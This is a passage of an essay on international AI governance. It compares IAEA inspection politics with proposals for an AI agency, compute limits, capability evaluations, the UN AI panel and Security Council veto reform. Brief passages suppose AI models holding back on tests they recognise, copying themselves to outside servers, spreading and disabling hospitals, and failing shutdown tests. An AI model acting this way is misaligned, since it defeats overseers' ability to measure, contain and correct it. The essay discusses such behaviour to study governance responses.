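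The IAEA's treatment of South Africa shows how a technical rule can give way to a moral judgement. The Board of Governors had regularly designated South Africa for a seat as the African member most advanced in nuclear technology. In 1976 the General Conference asked the Board to review this practice, saying that the apartheid government had no claim to represent Africa (IAEA, *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors*, 1976). In 1977 the Board gave the seat to Egypt, although South Africa's nuclear industry was still more advanced.

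Two years later the General Conference refused, by 49 votes to 24 with nine abstentions, to accept the credentials of South Africa's delegation. In the debate, recorded in the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Eleventh Plenary Meeting* (1980), Pakistan's delegate argued that tolerating South Africa to keep its cooperation would be giving in to blackmail. South Africa's delegate protested that the agency was a technical organization. The American delegate condemned apartheid but said that divisive political issues could only hinder such organizations.

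Finland objected that the vote amounted to suspending South Africa without following the Statute's suspension procedure. That procedure requires a two-thirds majority, which the 49 votes just exceeded, but it also requires a Board recommendation and persistent violations of the Statute or of a safeguards agreement.

The agency went on inspecting South Africa's safeguarded reactors, so the dispute did not end neutral measurement there. But inspectors could not enter a South African enrichment plant, and the country secretly built six nuclear weapons before dismantling them and joining the NPT in 1991. The Director General had warned the conference in 1979 to consider the prospect of wider safeguards before it voted. Nobody can say whether keeping South Africa in the conference would have opened the plant to inspectors sooner.

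An AI agency would face similar choices. If a government used AI to persecute a minority, other members might refuse to let it help run the agency, even if the government's laboratories passed every safety test. Many people would think less of an agency that ignored the persecution, but if the agency expelled the government, inspectors might lose their access.

### From a finding to a punishment

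Whether the IAEA describes the same inspection measurements as "non-compliance" can be a political choice. In 2003 the American government wanted the agency to use the word about Iran's undeclared nuclear work, because the Statute would then seem to require a report to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and preferred to avoid it. According to Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, the agency's lawyers told ElBaradei that he could choose, and he wrote of "breaches" instead.

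Findlay notes that members have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. He counts eight significant cases up to 2016, while VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counts six up to 2022. The Board has also treated the cases differently. It reported Libya to the Council "for information purposes only" after Libya gave up its weapons programme, and it did not report South Korea, whose scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The amounts were tiny and the government cooperated, so a fair judge might have been lenient too, but no rule required the Board to be lenient.

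The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it refused. The Council suspended those measures under the 2015 nuclear deal, and they returned in 2025 after the deal collapsed.

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, citing failures since 2019 to cooperate over nuclear material at undeclared sites, according to the Saudi Gazette. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has since suggested that the agency gave the attackers political cover. The timing doesn't prove the finding was wrong or that the Board knew the attack was coming. But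 governments that expect an accurate report to help their enemies have a reason to keep inspectors out.

Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. It has since admitted inspectors to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency now says it cannot give the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*.

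On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council again. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. Russia, China and Iran said the decision risked politicizing "what should fundamentally remain a technical matter".

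Iran complains that the resolution demands access to the bombed sites without mentioning who bombed them, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). This is a serious objection to the consequences for Iran, because the attackers faced no comparable penalty, but a weaker objection to the June 2025 finding, which dealt with Iran's conduct before the attacks.

### What an AI agency would inspect

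In May 2023, three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. This international authority would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could require audits, test systems against safety standards and restrict their use. The three thought tracking computing power and energy use would help verify compliance.

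The three also wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and let each country decide what an AI may say. A minimal world organization would need much the same limit. But companies below the threshold would not be inspected, so whoever set the threshold would also influence competition between companies, including OpenAI.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their agency would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each national regulator enforced common standards. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips. The UN's civil aviation agency already audits national aviation authorities similarly. The proposed system would leave most measurement to national officials, who might go easy on their own companies. Trade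 penalties would also hurt a small country like Fiji far more than the United States.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published the most detailed scheme, a draft treaty. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would track chips from the factory and check how people use them.

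The draft agreement would also ban research that would make AI training much more efficient, because such research could undermine the other limits. Inspectors can count chips in a warehouse, but they would have to interpret a mathematician's notes to decide whether her research was illegal. Governments would also use their intelligence services to look for violations, and other members might not trust what those services reported.

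The 2026 proposals are vaguer about method. Xinhua reports that when Guterres called for independent oversight in November, he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where makers are already held to account. But the published accounts of his speech, and of Amodei's earlier request for verification systems, do not specify what inspectors would count. The history of nuclear inspection suggests that settling this could take years. Mayhew writes that the UN's first atomic energy commission, founded in 1946, argued about inspectors' access and measurements until governments dissolved it in 1952 with almost nothing agreed.

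### Chips, calculations and capabilities

Nuclear accounting works because removing plutonium from a store reduces the amount left there. A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so inspectors couldn't detect the theft by looking for missing files and would have to count something else.

Chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium. They are physical objects, a few factories make the most advanced ones, and large clusters use a great deal of electricity. But new chips do more work than old ones, and chips differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data, so the agency would need a formula to convert every type into a common unit. An American and a Chinese manufacturer might each prefer a formula that made its own chips look weaker. The agency also could not tell from a count of chips whether a data centre is forecasting the weather or training a dangerous model.

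Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, is a more relevant measure. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, though a training run might achieve only 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 1,000 chips would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ calculations in about 29 days. Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach the ceiling but would pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² in 18 days.

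A fixed limit on compute becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Researchers at Epoch AI, an American research institute, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a run of 10²⁴ calculations could achieve what had taken eight times as many two years earlier. To keep the same level of capability out of reach, an AI agency would have to cut its limit by a factor of eight over those two years. Critics asked the IAEA for a cut of that size in its significant quantities, but it has kept its figures for decades.

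Training compute also doesn't measure what happens after training. A company can make a finished model more capable by giving it tools, letting it work longer on a problem or running many copies together, as in the breach of Hugging Face.

Measured capabilities come closest to the danger, and a limit on them would not become outdated when training became cheaper. But they are also the hardest to measure reliably. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because the tester gave it poor instructions, or because it has recognized the test and is holding back. Inspectors measuring uranium enrichment do not face this last problem. Developers may also train models on test questions, deliberately or not.

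An agency would probably use chips to find the places worth inspecting, compute to select the models worth testing, and capability tests to judge those models. Each measure would make up for some weaknesses of the others, but the agency would have to keep revising all of them.

### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose the agency wants to know whether a new model helps people make biological weapons. It would have to take six steps:

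1. **Choose the attacker.** A model that is no use to a trained virologist may still help a beginner, and the reverse is also possible. Evidence can show which attacker is more likely, but it is a value judgement how much to spend guarding against a rare but very capable one.
2. **Choose the tasks.** Nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to make a pandemic virus, so evaluators use harmless laboratory work or written questions. In the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, expert virologists answered about 22 per cent of questions in their own specialities correctly, and OpenAI's o3 model about 44 per cent. Whether good written answers lead to success in a laboratory is a factual question.
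3. **Bring out the model's full ability.** Evaluators can switch off its safeguards, give it tools or train it further on biology. How far they should go depends partly on what an attacker could do, which is a factual matter. When they should stop looking for hidden abilities depends on how bad it would be to miss one.
4. **Compare results with and without the model.** This is mostly technical. Evaluators can assign volunteers at random and hide from the scorers who had the model's help.
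5. **Draw a conclusion.** Suppose 10 of 100 volunteers succeed with only the internet, and 16 of another 100 succeed with the model as well. By the usual statistical standard, the model's true effect could be anything from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 15. If the developer has to prove safety, the model fails. If the agency has to prove danger, the model passes. The numbers don't say who should bear the burden of proof.
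6. **Decide what follows.** Governments could allow the release, restrict it to certain laboratories or forbid it. As with any limit on risk, this involves weighing lives against other goods.

Before any testing, governments could settle some of these choices in a treaty that specifies the attacker, sets the burden of proof and leaves the last step to a political body. The agency's staff would then work much like nuclear inspectors. They could test American and Chinese models by the same method, in English and Chinese, without telling the scorers which company had made each model.

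An AI agency would depend on judgement more than the IAEA does. Its experts would need to design new tasks for each generation of models, and most people with the right skills have worked for the companies under inspection. The agency could not publish every test, because the questions might help terrorists or let developers train their models to pass. Outsiders would therefore find its results harder to check than the weight of a plutonium sample.

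### A panel that advises but does not inspect

The UN already has an AI body that tries to stay neutral by doing much less than an agency like the IAEA. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research in a yearly report, which must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it, and writes shorter briefs, such as one on misaligned agents in September 2026. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 on the Secretary-General's recommendation, over American opposition.

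The panel cannot enter a laboratory, demand a company's records or report a government to the Security Council. It can describe an incident using only what companies and investigators release. If OpenAI had hidden the breach of Hugging Face, the panel would have had no power to uncover it.

This weakness also protects the panel from political pressure. No country faces sanctions because of the panel's findings, so governments have less reason to pressure its members than to pressure the IAEA's Director General. According to Xinhua, Guterres told the Security Council in November that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from. Governments can then disagree in the Global Dialogue about what to do.

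However, the panel is not neutral in every respect. The Assembly confined its work to non-military AI, which keeps some of the most dangerous systems off its agenda, much as nuclear inspectors never count the great powers' warheads. The panel's members must also choose how to describe what they study. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson objected that the September brief treated careless management at OpenAI as a problem of misaligned software. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the first leads towards liability for the company and the second towards research on the model.

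The panel could help an inspecting agency by publicly proposing test methods before anyone knew whose model would fail the tests. Governments would find it harder to dismiss a bad result if they had accepted the method beforehand. If new models appeared every few months, a yearly report would be too slow. The panel would then have to publish its methods more often, and its members would need access to models that companies had not yet released.

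## Vetoes and unequal representation in the Security Council

An AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA could report a dangerous laboratory but could not close it. It would have to ask the Security Council for a closure order, which any of the five permanent members could veto. Two of them, the United States and China, are home to nearly all the laboratories that such an order might target.

### How the Council votes

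Article 27 of the United Nations Charter gives each of the Council's fifteen members one vote. A procedural decision needs nine votes. Any other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The permanent members are Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. In practice, a permanent member that abstains does not block a resolution, so only a vote against counts as a veto.

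The ten elected members can also block decisions if enough of them act together. A draft needs nine votes, so the five permanent members need the support of at least four elected members, and seven elected members can defeat a draft by refusing to support it.

The Charter partly prevents governments from judging their own cases. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on its peaceful settlement under Chapter VI. But the rule does not cover enforcement under Chapter VII, so a permanent member may veto sanctions on itself.

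Governments often ignore even this limited rule. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have declared a referendum in Crimea invalid. The draft called for a peaceful settlement, so it came under Chapter VI. Yet according to *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* (Sievers and Daws, 2017), no Council member said at the meeting that Russia had to abstain.

### An order to inspect a laboratory

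Suppose a laboratory in California is training a model that has twice copied itself to outside servers during tests, and employees leak the results. Several Council members draft a Chapter VII resolution that would declare a threat to the peace, order the United States to admit inspectors within ten days, and halt the training until they report. Fourteen members vote for it, but the United States vetoes it. China could do the same if the laboratory were in Shanghai.

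The sponsors could try again under Chapter VI, which lets the Council investigate disputes, and argue that the United States must abstain because it is a party to the dispute. American diplomats could reply that this is a "situation" rather than a dispute, which creates no duty to abstain. Even if the sponsors won that argument, inspectors would probably still need American permission to enter, because Chapter VI mostly limits the Council to recommendations.

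They could also call the investigation procedural, since the Council may set up subsidiary bodies for its own work. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's early practice, lists fact-finding bodies among the matters on which members disagreed about the voting rule. In 1948 the Soviet Union blocked a subcommittee on the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia by voting first against treating the proposal as procedural and then against the proposal itself. In 1959 the Council's president ruled that a subcommittee on Laos was procedural, and the subcommittee went ahead although the Soviet Union voted against it. A similar subcommittee could study the leaked test results but could not compel the laboratory to admit it.

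A rule for all countries would have a better chance of passing. The United States might support it or abstain, and would then have a legal duty to obey it. But if the United States later broke the rule, it could veto any penalty.

The Council could do much more about an AI laboratory in Brazil than about one in California. If nine members voted for an inspection and no permanent member vetoed it, Brazil would have to admit the inspectors or risk sanctions. Permanent members also use their vetoes to protect friendly countries, as Russia did for Syria and the United States has often done for Israel. A laboratory in South Korea or the United Arab Emirates might therefore be almost as safe from a Council order as one in California. The Council can act most easily against countries that no permanent member protects, and few of them are likely to build frontier AI.

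The veto is a much greater obstacle to preventing a loss of control at its source than to limiting the damage afterwards. If the Californian model had spread to rented servers in 30 countries and was disabling hospitals, the American government would probably want help. The Council could order every state to find and shut down the copies, and no permanent member would have much reason to object. They would also have little reason to block action against a sect trying to make a pathogen.

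### Effectiveness and legitimacy

Critics of the Council often conflate two objections. One is that the veto makes the Council ineffective, as in the Californian case. The other is that its membership makes it illegitimate, because a body that represents so few of the world's people has no right to command the rest, however well it works.

The five permanent members have about a quarter of the world's population, and more than two-thirds of those people live in China. India has more people than any of them but no permanent seat, and none of Africa's 54 countries has one either. Kenya told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the equality proclaimed there ends at the Council's doors, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad.

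The permanent members have a much larger share of the companies that develop frontier AI. Of the 16 companies that signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, nine were based in the United States, one in China and one in France. The other five were based in Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. This count understates the permanent members' share because most leading Chinese developers did not sign.

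A Nigerian therefore has two grievances. Her government cannot make the Council stop an American laboratory that endangers her, and it has no guaranteed vote on whether the Council restricts laboratories in Nigeria.

A more representative Council could find it harder to act, although many governments expect one reform to satisfy both complaints. The United Nations' *General Assembly Hears Renewed Appeals for Substantive Security Council Reform* reports that in 2022 India, speaking also for Brazil, Germany and Japan, called representation a precondition for legitimacy and effectiveness. African governments want two permanent seats with the same right of veto as the present five, according to the United Nations' *With Violent Conflicts Increasing, Speakers Say Security Council Reforms Crucial*. The African Union opposes the veto in principle but says new permanent members should have it for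 as long as the old ones do.

The demand for new permanent members with vetoes is fair, but meeting it would increase the number of governments able to block a decision. Suppose each permanent member has a 10 per cent chance, an invented figure, of opposing any given draft on AI, independently of the others. The draft's chance of avoiding a veto would then be 59 per cent with five permanent members and 48 per cent with seven.

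Abolishing the veto without changing the membership could make the Council less legitimate, because any nine members could then bind everyone. In 2026, the nine members with the smallest populations were Bahrain, Latvia, Panama, Liberia, Denmark, Greece, Somalia, Colombia and France. Together they had about 170 million people, or 2 per cent of humanity, and without the veto they could have ordered India to close its data centres. Those nine would rarely vote as a bloc against the rest, but India would have good reason to object to a rule that allowed it.

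Italy, Pakistan, Canada and Türkiye belong to a group that wants a Council of 27 members with no new permanent seats, according to The Free Press Journal's *UNSC Reform Cannot Remain Hostage To Interests Of A Select Few Nations*. This would improve representation without adding vetoes, but India objects that the five permanent members would keep their control over decisions.

Permanent members could also give up the veto on particular subjects. France and Britain have promised not to vote against credible draft resolutions aimed at stopping genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. A similar promise about AI systems that fail shutdown tests would be valuable if the United States and China made it, but neither has made the promise on atrocities.

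### The case for keeping the veto

Defenders of the veto can use the sovereigntists' point that no rule on AI works against the will of a great power. If the Council's other fourteen members ordered the United States to admit inspectors and it refused, they would have to choose between doing nothing, imposing sanctions that would badly damage their own economies, and threatening a nuclear power. On this view, the veto keeps the Council from giving orders that a great power would ignore or that might start a war.

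The veto also gives great powers a reason to stay in the organization. The United States never joined the League of Nations, and Japan and Germany announced their withdrawal in 1933. Habermas describes the veto as a concession made to secure the major powers' cooperation, though he calls it a major obstacle to the Council's effectiveness. He thinks the project of a world order under law is bound to fail without American support.

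This argument is a strong defence of an American or Chinese veto over orders directed at their own laboratories, but a weak defence of a veto over an inspection in Brazil, which other governments could enforce. It also does little to justify the British and French vetoes, since neither country has anything like American or Chinese power over AI.

Even the strongest countries are also less independent than the defence implies. American laboratories depend on chips from Taiwan, whose factories use machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A Council order could give foreign suppliers a legal reason to withhold their products. It could also strengthen the position of American judges, legislators and employees who already wanted the laboratory inspected. But suppliers would risk American retaliation, and most governments would probably hesitate.

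### Reform since the Pact for the Future

In *The Divided West*, Habermas wants to change the Security Council's membership and decision-making to fit the present distribution of power, rather than simply abolish the veto. He wants adequate representation for the major powers and for whole continents. He also wants the Council to take account of a superpower's legitimate interests, so that the superpower remains part of the organization.

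His other conditions are harder to reconcile with the present Council. He wants the Council to choose its cases and pass its resolutions independently of national interests, under rules that define when the UN is "authorized and obligated" to act. The UN would need more money and more reliable access to its members' resources. He would also give non-governmental organizations a continuous presence at the UN and have them report to national parliaments, so that a well-informed world public could judge its decisions.

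For AI, such a rule might oblige the Council to take up any case in which a developer continued training after its system had failed a shutdown test. Governments could no longer keep an awkward case off the agenda, but the host country could still veto the remedy unless the voting rule also changed.

Governments have agreed that reform is urgent, but not on what to change. In the Pact for the Future, adopted on 22 September 2024, they promised to enlarge the Council, treat Africa's under-representation as a priority, and work harder to agree on the future of the veto, including possible limits on its use. About 60 delegations discussed reform in the Assembly in November 2025 and widely agreed that it was needed, according to the United Nations' *True Security Council Reform Crucial to Regaining Public Trust*.

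In July 2026 the Assembly postponed the negotiations to its next session. India's ambassador complained that 17 rounds had produced nothing, according to Business Standard's *UNSC reform process cannot be held hostage by divisive interests*. Elbalad reports that two months later Spain called for abolishing the veto, while Russia supported more seats for Asia, Africa and Latin America but insisted that permanent members keep their privileges.

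China also supports more seats for developing countries but opposes the methods that might produce an agreement soon. On 22 October 2026 its ambassador, Fu Cong, rejected fixed timelines, step-by-step changes and negotiations on a written text before governments had reached a clear consensus. Xinhua's *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026) reports that he also spoke favourably of seats that would rotate among a region's countries.

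Any change to the Charter needs the support of two-thirds of UN members, and all five permanent members must ratify it. When the Assembly voted in 1963 to add four elected seats to the Council, France and the Soviet Union voted against and Britain and the United States abstained, yet all five permanent members had ratified the change by August 1965. That change did not affect the veto, though, and limiting the veto would take far more power from them.

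Governments made one smaller reform without amending the Charter. Under resolution 76/262 of 26 April 2022, the General Assembly must meet within ten working days of any veto to debate the matter, unless an emergency session is already discussing it. INDIA New England News' *UNGA President Says “Small Steps” Made Toward UN Security Council Reform* reports that in April 2026 the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, pointed to a debate that followed a veto on the Strait of Hormuz. If the United States vetoed the inspection in California, other governments could question it in public, but it would not have to answer and the veto would stand.

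### Ways around the Council

Governments that cannot get an AI rule through the Council have other places to try. The main ones differ in whom they can bind and whom they represent:

| Route | Whom it can bind | Whom it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council | All UN members, if no permanent member votes against | Fifteen governments, five of them permanently |
| General Assembly, including under Uniting for Peace | No state, on questions of AI safety | All 193 members, with one vote each |
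| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Nobody | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society taking part |
| Treaty | States that ratify it | The states that negotiate and join it |
| Coalition of willing states | Members that agree to be bound | Its own members |

The Assembly is more representative than the Council, although Tuvalu's vote there counts as much as India's. Under Article 11 of the United Nations Charter, the Assembly can discuss threats to peace but must refer any question that requires action to the Council. It can also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, as it did on states' duties over climate change. An opinion on governments' duties to one another when they host dangerous AI would not bind them, but national courts could cite it.

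The Assembly's Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), it led to a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would connect existing efforts to govern AI and develop shared minimum safety standards. Chatham House thinks this could strengthen weaker countries' position but could not counter American and Chinese dominance. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Baerbock admitted agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible".

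A treaty could turn that discussion into law. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI in September 2026. But the United States and China could each refuse to join, which would protect their laboratories as effectively as a veto does.

The Assembly can respond faster under Uniting for Peace, a resolution of November 1950. If a veto prevents the Council from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace, the Assembly can recommend collective measures. Nine Council members can call an emergency session, and no permanent member can veto the request. The Council called one after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and on 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to five to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia did not.

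In the Californian case, the Assembly could recommend that governments stop supplying the laboratory until it admitted inspectors. It could not recommend armed force, because the 1950 resolution allows that only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Governments could ignore the recommendation, but those that already wanted to restrict supplies could cite it.

Coalitions can make commitments without waiting for every government. In September 2026 a group led by Norway and Finland called for stronger control of frontier AI. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes that neither the United States nor China took part. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), apparently describing the same statement, counts 20 countries and the European Union. Canada, Australia and other democracies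 signed, as did the United Arab Emirates, but Britain did not.

China launched its own coalition, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). If the two groups adopted different safety standards, a developer could choose to work under the weaker standards.

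Middle powers lack the coercive power of the United States or China, as GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* notes. Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, an American research organization, told GZERO that middle powers are more likely to succeed when they focus on a narrow issue and avoid confronting the great powers directly. A coalition of middle powers would therefore be suited to sharing tests and incident reports, but not to trying to stop an American training run.

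The Netherlands gives the group led by Norway and Finland one unusual source of influence, because the Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines. A Dutch ban on exporting these machines could eventually slow AI development everywhere. But existing factories would keep running, so the ban would come too late to stop a training run already under way. It would also raise the price of chips for countries that had done nothing dangerous.

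Countries outside a coalition may therefore trust it no more than they trust the Council. In September 2026, Pakistan supported calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". As an elected member of the Council that year, it could vote on any draft there, but it would have no vote in a coalition of chip suppliers.
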